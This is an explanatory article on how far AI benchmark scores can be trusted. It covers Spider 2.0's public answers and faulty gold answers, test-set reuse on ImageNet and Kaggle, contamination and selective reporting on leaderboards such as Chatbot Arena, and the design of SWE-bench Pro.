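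Few people seem to use LiveSQLBench so far. In June 2026, the comparison site LLM Stats listed only one result for it, a score of 40.2% by the model MiniMax M3, so there was no ranking to trust. BIRD's older leaderboard had about 100 entries by October 2025, and companies such as Google still announce their results on it.

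## Spider 2.0: public answers and a fast-rising leaderboard

The team behind Spider 2.0, Spider's successor, published the answers in December 2024, seven weeks after releasing the full set of tasks. Unlike the makers of LiveSQLBench, the team had no new test set ready at the time. The leaderboard stayed open, and by May 2026 the top score on the version hosted by the data company Snowflake had risen from about 24% to 90%.

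### Business databases and longer queries

*Spider 2.0* has 632 tasks on 213 databases. Most come from Google's BigQuery and Snowflake, two cloud services that companies use to store and analyse data. The databases have 744 columns on average, compared with 27 in Spider, and many have over 1,000. Some columns hold lists or nested records, which a query has to unpack before it can read a value.

Each database system has its own dialect of SQL, with functions that other systems lack or name differently. The average gold query in Spider 2.0 uses seven such functions and is about 148 words long, eight times as long as the average in Spider. One task is to find the product that customers bought in the largest quantity alongside a particular Google T-shirt in December 2020.

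The full benchmark gives an agent a project folder with code and documentation, and lets it run queries and react to the results. Two smaller versions, Lite and Snow, have 547 tasks each and require only a query. Snow keeps all its databases on Snowflake, where participants can use them for free.

Systems that had done well on older benchmarks solved few Spider 2.0 tasks. SFT CodeS-15B, which scored 59.3% on BIRD, solved four Lite tasks and no Snow tasks. CHESS had beaten DAIL-SQL by nine points on BIRD but solved 21 Lite tasks, while DAIL-SQL solved 31, though this reversal could be luck. The best agent, based on OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the full benchmark.

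### No training set, and mostly public databases

Lite and Snow have only test tasks, with no training or development part, so the usual sense of "held-out schema" doesn't apply. A team can train its system on Spider or BIRD, whose databases are different, but its language model's training data may already include material about Spider 2.0's databases. The benchmark's team collected many of them from BigQuery's public data and Snowflake's marketplace. It took the original queries from tutorials, forums and open-source projects, some of which explain how to query these databases.

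To keep models from reproducing memorized queries, annotators rewrote those queries. In 84.2% of cases they made surface changes, such as tightening a filter or ranking all website channels where the original named one. In 42% they changed the meaning, for example by merging a query about geography with one about weather. The other 58% may still follow the original query's basic plan.

Rewriting a query doesn't make its schema unfamiliar. A model trained on many Google Analytics tutorials can predict where that product stores its page views. This helps a company that uses Google Analytics, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle tables the company designed itself.

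### How the answers became public

The team released 190 tasks in August 2024, warning in the *Spider 2.0* repository that they might contain errors and asking for feedback. The full set followed on 4 November, with gold answers for only some tasks. According to the *Spider 2.0* instructions from that month, to get a full score, teams had to send the organisers their code, any keys needed to use paid models, and a count of the tokens used. Results usually took up to ten days.

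On 24 December the team released all the tasks and gold answers so that people could score their own systems. These gold answers are result tables, and most of the gold queries stayed private. Two weeks later, the team advised against training models on the few queries it had released, which were meant to help people write prompts, but it had no way to enforce this.

More changes followed in 2025, according to the project's *Spider 2.0* update notes and an audit by Jin and Zhu.

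| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Release of "gold tables", a list of the database tables that each gold query uses |
| 22 May | Withdrawal of the original 632-task version, leaving Lite, Snow and a set of 68 project tasks |
| 13 July | Rewording of Snow questions to remove ambiguities |
| 29 October | Repairs to the marking program and updates to the gold queries |

All of Snow's gold answers are public, although the same notes still said in November 2025 that only some gold answers were. When EmergenceAI started *Spider2-E*, a corrected copy of the benchmark, in spring 2026, the original had 120 gold queries and 1,544 result tables for the 547 tasks. Many tasks have several result tables, and a system passes if it matches any of them.

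The team gave only one reason for releasing the answers, which was the demand for evaluation. Testing other people's agents also took the organisers' time, and each run used paid models, which probably influenced the decision. Public answers are also easier to correct, because outsiders can see the errors and report them. The team asked for feedback early and kept a public log of data changes, which suggests that it valued this. In a conference talk in April 2025, the *Spider 2.0* team called annotation expensive and hard to scale, which may explain why it didn't write a new hidden test set.

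### What a result table gives away

With the result tables, a team can score its system as often as it likes, so nothing limits adaptive overfitting. The team can also rebuild the missing queries by having an agent write hundreds of queries for a task and keeping one whose result matches, which can then be used as a training example. Keeping most of the gold queries private therefore gives little protection. The list of gold tables makes the search easier by showing which of a database's many tables the task needs. The organisers leave entries that use this list out of the ranking, but they rely on teams to disclose that they used it.

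The tables also reveal conventions that the questions leave out. For example, Jin and Zhu found seven tasks in the August 2025 version that a system could pass only by removing quotation marks from its output. A team that compares its results with the public tables would soon notice this and add a rule to remove the marks, and its score would rise without any improvement in its SQL.

Copying is also possible because the marking program compares only results and accepts either a query or a finished result table. A query can contain the expected answer as fixed text. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* (2026) reports one such case among the answers from the company's own system. The company's corrected version of the benchmark rejects queries that never read from a table or that pair codes with long ready-made answers.

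The organisers still validate the scores on the official leaderboard. They can run a team's code, as they did in November 2024, to confirm that the system produces the reported answers, and they may catch crude copying. But they can't see how often the team checked its work against the public answers beforehand.

### Better models or better agents?

The team's baseline, Spider-Agent with o1-preview, scored 23.58% on Snow, or 129 tasks. By 31 May 2026, Native mini led the *Spider 2.0* leaderboard with 90.31%, or 494 tasks. A year earlier, the *Spider 2.0* team had counted 349 tasks that at least one method could solve. Native mini therefore solved at least 145 tasks that no method had solved by then, unless changes to the questions or the marking account for some of them.

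Chance is a smaller problem here than on Spider, because the tasks cover 152 databases instead of 40. A score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the tasks are independent. Native mini's lead of 22 tasks over the runner-up, from AT&T and RelationalAI, is probably not luck, but fourth and fifth place are only one task apart, so their order could be.

Stronger models explain part of the rise. Spider-Agent scored 13.0% with GPT-4o, 25.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 31.1% with Qwen3-Coder. Another agent, ReFoRCE, rose from 31.3% with o1-preview to 62.9% with the later o3. But agents built on the same model also differ greatly, as these leaderboard scores show.

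| Model | Spider-Agent | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.6 | ReFoRCE 31.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.8 | Chat2DB-Agent 38.4, WindAgent 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.8 | ReFoRCE 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 | AutoLink 54.8, DSR-SQL 63.8 |

Replacing Spider-Agent with DSR-SQL while keeping DeepSeek-R1 as the model added 53 points, more than any change of model within one agent. JetBrains' *#1 on Spider 2.0–DBT Benchmark* (2026) similarly attributes the winning team's biggest gains on the separate leaderboard for project tasks to better context and a stricter workflow, not to a better model.

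The choice of agent can also reverse the order of the models. With Spider-Agent, o1-preview beat DeepSeek-V3 by 15 points, but with ReFoRCE it trailed by seven. The two ReFoRCE entries may use different versions of the agent, so the reversal is uncertain. Still, someone who chooses a model from this leaderboard is judging it partly by the software around it.

None of these comparisons can distinguish a better agent from one that its makers fitted to the public answers. The team built Spider-Agent before it released those answers, while most rival agents came later. Testing the agents on new tasks from other databases would separate the two explanations. Running the unchanged Spider-Agent with a current model would also help, since the newest models listed with it date from 2025. The leaderboard provides little evidence either way, because its top four entries don't name their language model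 and the highest-ranked entry with a cited paper, DSR-SQL, is in 13th place.

### Old scores beside new ones

Changes to the benchmark may also account for part of the rise. In a note on the leaderboard, the team says it is keeping the questions fixed while it checks the marking, but it had already reworded Snow questions in July 2025. That October it repaired the marking program and updated the scores of the methods it considered affected.

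The early baselines' scores seem not to have been updated after the questions were repaired. The 2025 revision of the *Spider 2.0* paper gives Snow scores for ten systems, and in May 2026 nine of them had exactly the same score on the leaderboard. The tenth, Spider-Agent with o1-preview, had one fewer task correct. The repairs may have made no difference to these systems, but it is more likely that nobody ran them again on the new questions, since rewording alone would usually change a few answers. The scores of 23.58% and 90.31% therefore probably come from different versions of the test.

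### Faulty answers and changing data

The benchmark's team had at least three annotators review every task. The first check found errors in 45% of the tasks, a second check found errors in 5%, and the team corrected these errors. Jin and Zhu still judged 76 (62.8%) of the 121 Snow tasks with public gold queries to be faulty.

One of these tasks is to find the weather within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for locating a point takes the longitude first, but the annotators gave the latitude first, so their query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

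The 62.8% figure applies to the annotations of 20 August 2025, before the October update. Jin and Zhu didn't repeat the audit, so how much that update fixed is unknown. The July rewording apparently fixed little. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues had examined the same 121 tasks with the older questions and counted 80 faulty ones, only four more than in the later audit. At least one unsound gold query remained until spring 2026, when EmergenceAI replaced it. It computed people's ages from the current date, so its result changed every year. The 121 tasks are also not a random sample, since the Spider 2.0 team chose which queries to release, and the other 426 may be better or worse.

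Even a correct answer can go out of date, because many of the databases are live while the gold result tables record their contents at one moment. Emergence AI examined all 32 tasks on which its system failed to match an accepted answer and blamed the benchmark for 28. It attributed 20 to changed data, five to differences between BigQuery and Snowflake, and three to databases whose owners had withdrawn them. In one task, a count of cancer cases had grown from 3,373 to 3,377.

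Emergence AI has an interest in this verdict because it was explaining its own system's failures. For 18 of the 20 tasks with supposedly changed data, no gold query is public, so the company couldn't rerun one to check. Some cases still look clear, such as place codes that now have a different format. Others could be ordinary mistakes, such as a result with the right rows in the wrong order or an account balance with the opposite sign. Emergence AI concedes that the balance discrepancy may have a different cause.

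The company's corrections also favour its own system. The company removed 23 of the 32 tasks and, for five more, added the result of an agent's query as an accepted answer. If the system attempted all 547 tasks and the added answers are its own, its score would rise from 94.1% to 99.2% with no change to the system. The corrections still address a real problem, because if the 23 removed tasks are indeed impossible to reproduce, a perfect system that queried the live data in spring 2026 would have scored at most 95.8%.

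The three tasks with withdrawn databases could serve as a test for copying. No query can answer them now, so a system first run after the withdrawal could pass them only by copying or memorising the stored result. The organisers could check recent entries for this, unless they ran those entries on a saved copy of the data.

### What a score of 90% can mean

If the October update corrected most of the faulty answers, Native mini can produce the right result for about nine in ten of these tasks. That is plausible for a system from 2026, given that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 97.4% of an easier set of questions about databases that were new to it. Native mini's score would still be weak evidence of how well it handles databases whose answers its makers had never seen, because they could have tuned it on every task in the test.

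If most of the faults remain, the score can't measure correct SQL. Native mini failed only 53 tasks. Even if all 53 were among the 76 that Jin and Zhu judged faulty, it would have passed the other 23. If its failures were spread evenly over the benchmark, it would have passed about 69 faulty tasks. Some of those passes would be harmless, since 18 of the faulty tasks have ambiguous questions and a wrong condition doesn't always change the result. But a system that correctly gives the longitude first will not reproduce the expected table of Ukrainian weather. To pass that task, it would have to make the annotators' mistake, and its makers could use the public result tables to train it to do so.

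Jin and Zhu identify 20 of the faulty tasks by number, including the one about the weather, and none of them is on Emergence AI's list of mismatches. If the company's system attempted every task, it matched an accepted answer on all 20. Either the organisers had corrected those answers by then, or they accept a correct result alongside the faulty one, or the system reproduced the faults. Anyone with access to the data can check the weather task by running its query with the coordinates in the right order and comparing the result with the accepted tables.

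## Repeated use of test sets: ImageNet and Kaggle

Spider 2.0's participants can check their systems against the public answers as often as they like. Image-recognition researchers did much the same for almost a decade with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In theory, reusing a test set this way can make its scores meaningless. Two studies from 2019 measured the effect and found it much smaller than the theory allows.

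### How far off can a score be?

Part of any test score is luck, because the test has only *n* examples. Suppose people choose *k* systems before they see any scores. Then, with at least 95% probability, none of the *k* scores is further from its long-run value than

√(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of systems matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 4,000 test examples, the limit is 3.6 percentage points for 1,000 systems and 3.9 for 4,000.

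This limit no longer holds once people use earlier scores to decide what to submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and keeps the half or so that score above 50%. The kept lists average about 50.6%. The attacker then submits a final list made of their majority answer for each label. That list scores about 61%, although the attacker has learned nothing about the task and would still get only 50% on new examples.

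| Lists submitted | Largest error if all were chosen in advance | Inflation of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| 4,000 | 3.9 | 21.4 |

The random lists stay within the limit, but a single extra submission that depends on their scores is enough to exceed it threefold. That submission's error grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*) instead of √((log *k*)/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions nearly doubles it.

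Nobody builds a serious system this way, but honest analysts can make a similar mistake by picking the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fitting a model to them on the same data. The model can show statistically significant relationships even if none exist, an effect known as Freedman's paradox.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 70%, a submission that scores 70.8% gets the reply "70%", so the participant learns only that it was not a clear improvement. A submission that scores 71.4% gets the reply "71%", and a later one must then beat 72% to raise the reported score again. At that margin, the reported score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions someone makes, so the replies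 reveal little about the hidden labels.

In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack, the Ladder's score was only slightly too high. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker. The worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of labels. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, their formula only guarantees an error below about 22 points, so the practical case for the Ladder depends on the experiments.

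The Ladder also has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best scores the Ladder releases, and proposes publishing a noisier estimate instead.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed another method, the reusable holdout. Analysts can use the training data freely but can access the test data, or holdout, only through a program that compares a system's average score on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are further apart, such as 80% on the training data and 72% on the holdout, it returns the holdout score with some random noise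 added.

The noise keeps any single test example from having much influence on the replies, so analysts can't easily fit their systems to particular examples. The number of checks the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the holdout's size, *n*, as long as the analyst's results fail the comparison no more than roughly *n*² times. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which would not hold for benchmark questions grouped by database.

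### New test images for old models

ImageNet had neither safeguard. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that were as similar as possible to the old ones. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection that the original creators had used. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. Crowd workers then picked out the images that showed the right object, following the original instructions. The researchers ran both the old and new images through models published over about a decade.

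Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 10 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
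| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, since the margin of error on the new tests is about one point. The better models, which were mostly the later ones, lost less. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, the later models should have lost the most, because their makers had more earlier scores to learn from.

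Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To check how much this could matter, they built three new versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, but the versions differed in how readily crowd workers had recognised the objects. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match ImageNet, 3.2 points lower on a version with clearer images, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the clearest images. Small choices in selecting the images therefore moved average accuracy by up to 14 points.

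This is good evidence that overfitting did not create the apparent progress on ImageNet. It doesn't rule out overfitting altogether, because repeated testing could have raised all the scores by a similar amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and their design can't separate that effect from the effect of harder images.

### Why the order can survive

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how every score can fall without any system overtaking another. Each system has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A system's expected accuracy is then

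Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Harder images raise *μ* for every system, so accuracy falls but the order still depends only on *s*. If the new images lower one system from 80% to 67%, they lower another from 75% to about 61%.

The gap in this example grows from five points to six because scores near 100% leave little room for differences. The same effect seems to explain the slope of 1.7 on CIFAR-10. After converting the scores with the inverse of Φ, the best CIFAR-10 model in the table leads the worst by 1.08 units on both the old and the new images. The lead didn't shrink, which is evidence against overfitting, but its growth in percentage points doesn't show that better models handle harder images better.

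The model assumes that one kind of skill matters for all images and that difficulty affects every system alike. These assumptions failed for Spider's reworded questions, which hurt the systems that relied most on matching column names.

The wide range of scores also helps keep the ranking stable. The ImageNet models had accuracies from 21% to 83% on the original test set, so changes of a few points would hardly affect the order of most of them. At the top, where the scores were close, PNASNet dropped from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, much as Spider's leading systems changed places on its hidden test set.

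### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests are a cleaner test of adaptive overfitting. The organisers usually divide the test examples at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers for all of them without knowing which are which, and see only their public score until the contest ends, when the organisers use the private scores to pick the winner. Because the two parts come from the same data, a consistent drop from public to private scores is a sign of overfitting.

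Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these contests, 34 used plain accuracy as the score. For most of those, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and about as many differences were negative as positive.

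Five contests had larger drops. One did not split its test examples randomly, and the other four had very small test sets. One of those four had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had either a public part of 90 examples or a private part of 100 or 209.

Roelofs and colleagues looked more closely at the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the largest of which had 35,247. Even among the best tenth of submissions, public and private accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point. The differences were still larger than randomly splitting the test data into public and private parts would usually produce, and this excess was greater for the best submissions than for each team's first. This pattern fits mild overfitting, but many submissions used similar methods, so it is hard to judge how unusual the differences are.

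*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the site's contests, also found that public and private scores were usually correlated. One exception was a brain tumour contest, where the two scores were on different scales.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this because Kaggle already restricted how often people could submit, so the contests don't show whether overfitting would have stayed small without those restrictions. The study shares four authors with the ImageNet study but uses different data and methods.

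The attack on the leaderboard worked because the attacker combined many lists in a way no ordinary developer would. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Another possible reason is that competing systems are very similar. Recht and colleagues found that the neural networks they tested on CIFAR-10 made many of the same errors, which reduces the chance of picking one that was merely lucky on the test.

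### Small tests and close finishes

Based on the accuracy contests they studied, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Spider's hidden test set was about a fifth of that size. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work in which scores often fell between tuning and final testing, especially on datasets of about 1,000 examples or fewer.

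Test size matters even more when ranking two similar systems. Suppose one system is truly one percentage point more accurate than another, and on a tenth of the questions one system is right and the other is wrong. With 1,000 independent questions, the worse system will score higher about one time in six. With 10,000, this will happen less than once in a thousand tests.

Blum and Hardt found a close finish in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. They compared the leader on the public part of the test set with the next nine submissions, using 8,400 private examples. After they allowed for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. When they rescored all 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, a few of the top ten changed places, but these changes were also too small to be meaningful.

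Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because chance can reorder teams with nearly equal scores. Their study is therefore strong evidence about scores, but much weaker evidence about whether the winner of a contest was the best.

A test that is too small can't reveal overfitting either. *MS MARCO* (2021), which analyses a benchmark for search engines, compares the ranking on its public leaderboard of 5,793 queries with the ranking on 45 private queries. The public leader lost first place on the private queries, and came fifth or sixth when the marking was more complete. This could be overfitting, but with so few private queries it could also be luck.

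### Unequal exposure in language models

The ImageNet models mostly learned from the same training images, and their makers all had access to the same test. Language models differ in their training data, and some companies get more chances to practise on a test than others.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and Kaggle, is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In his book on benchmarks, published in October 2026, he credits researchers' habits more than statistical methods with keeping rankings reliable. In an article for the institute, he describes ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. These designs were all trained on the same data, unlike the finished language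 models on a leaderboard.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that models can differ greatly in their exposure to a test. The study prompted four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, with a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including the reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

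The researchers then recalculated the average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Without credit for reproduced questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but it may not be the weakest of the four, because it might be able to get the answers it has memorized right without memorization. If it could have earned about 70% of its lost points that way, it would still lead. The original ranking is unreliable, and the adjusted one may be wrong too. Xiao and Cheng found almost no change in order among 47 models, but those models were older, so the result may not hold for current ones.

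In *Position* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues call leakage and contamination the most important problems in evaluating generative AI. They work at Kaggle and recommend competitions as the best remedy. New private test data would remove the advantage of remembered answers, but the ranking would still be unfair if some entrants could take the test many times and publish only their best result.

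### Private tests and selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. It let some companies test several versions of a model privately without publishing all the scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in 2025, ten from Google in the first three months of that year, and none from academic laboratories.

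The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to show that picking the best of several scores gives an inflated result even when the versions are equally good. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, about 20 points for each copy. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical and had similar margins, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

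Companies normally test versions that differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best is real. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Choosing the better version isn't misleading in itself if the company releases it, but Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the listed model was available to the public. The size of the typical gain is unclear, because Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

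Private tests also give companies more data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A company with more of this data could therefore climb the ranking without building a generally better model.

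Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this interest. Their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the site's policies. The researchers recommend that Chatbot Arena limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time, and publish every score, including those from private tests. Readers could then see how many versions a company tried to get its best score, and discount that score accordingly.

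## SWE-bench Pro: private code repositories as test material

SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, includes code repositories that were never public, for the same reason that Spider holds out database schemas. Programming benchmarks take their tasks from repositories, which store a project's files and a record of every change to them. A model trained on a repository has already learned where things are in it, much as a system trained on a database has learned its columns.

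### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Pro was meant to replace SWE-bench, which uses 12 public Python projects. Each SWE-bench task gives a model a project's code and a bug report or feature request from GitHub. The model must change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its changes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

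Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they judged 59.4% of the tasks flawed. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task's description mentions only one of three faults that the original programmers fixed together, but its tests cover all three.

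A model that had seen the original fix would know the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled other fixes. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so its examples show that contamination occurred but don't show which model gained most from it.

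In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed four models a task's ID and revealed its description piece by piece, while human judges looked for details in the output that could not have come from the prompt. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks. Some of those signs are weak, because a model can predict which file contains a bug from general familiarity with the project. But on more than 18% of tasks, each model produced code from the fix or details of the tests, which are much harder to predict.

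OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A system that could neither guess nor remember the missing details would score at most about 84%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. A strong model can guess some names from a project's conventions, but memory probably accounts for some of these passes.

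The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, which it called a relatively low rate. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gave that estimate but labelled the benchmark "Flawed". Many models' scores had also become too close to rank. In Morph's list from that month, the models in places 8 to 15 are about three tasks apart.

### Public, held-out and commercial repositories

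*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 tasks into three parts. As in a database split, no repository appears in more than one part.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | Access to the tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | open-source projects | anyone | published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | open-source projects | Scale | not published |
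| Commercial | 276 | 18 | start-ups' private code | Scale | published |

The open-source projects all use "copyleft" licences such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute software derived from it must release their source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this condition to deter companies from training commercial models on the code. But the code is easy to download, and a company that believes the condition does not apply to training has little reason to exclude the code.

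OpenAI questioned models and found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The licences may have limited contamination, or the projects may have fewer copies and discussions online than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's check can't distinguish between these explanations.

The held-out part keeps its tasks secret, but the code is public, so a model may have been trained on all 12 repositories, including the fixes, even if no one leaked a task. This part can show whether developers have tuned their systems to the 731 public tasks, as Scale intends, but it gives little protection against contamination. Only the commercial part keeps both the tasks and the code private.

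SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also larger. The average fix changes 107 lines in four files, while 161 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines. To avoid problems like the unmentioned `get_annotation`, people wrote a list of requirements for every task and specified function names where the tests depended on them. GPT-5 scored 25.9% on the public part with this information and 8.4% without it.

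### Scores on public and commercial code

For the original paper, Scale AI allowed each model 50 turns and $2 per task on both parts, since a fair comparison needs the same limits. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on each part by the six entries with scores on both.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
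| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the models changes on the commercial tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. Opus 4.1 moves from third place to first, and Gemini moves ahead of Sonnet 4. Both changes could be due to chance, since Opus 4.1 solves only about six more commercial tasks than GPT-5 (high), and Gemini solves about three more than Sonnet 4.

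Later tables can make the drop from public to commercial scores look much larger than it was. Scale reran several models on the public part with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, which raised Sonnet 4's score to 42.7%. Morph lists that figure beside the old commercial score of 9.1%, a difference of almost 34 points. About 25 of those points come from the looser limits. The original paper makes a similar mistake when it contrasts public scores above 40% with commercial scores below 20%.

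Four newer models have scores on both parts using the same agent software, mini-swe-agent. The public scores below come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the commercial scores come from Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboard in September 2026. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
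| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

Muse Spark 1.1, made by Meta, leads on both public and commercial code, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 swap second and last place among the four models. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on public code and trailed it by 3.7 on commercial code. If these two models' four scores are independent, that swing is about 2.1 standard errors. It is also the largest swing among the six possible pairs of models, so it suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. Even so, a company choosing between these two models for its own private code should not rely on the public ranking.

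### Unfamiliar code or harder code?

Scale Labs says the commercial part gives "a more realistic measure of generalization". That may be true, but the lower scores on it don't show that models had memorised the public code, because the commercial tasks may be harder.

Scores vary a lot between repositories. Deng and colleagues report that no model solved as many as 10% of the tasks in some public repositories, while some models solved over half in others. If a model's success rate had a standard deviation of 15 points between repositories, the difference between averages over 11 and 18 repositories would have a standard error of nearly six points. The choice of repositories could then account for much of a ten-point drop. Start-ups' code may also have less documentation or use languages that models handle less well.

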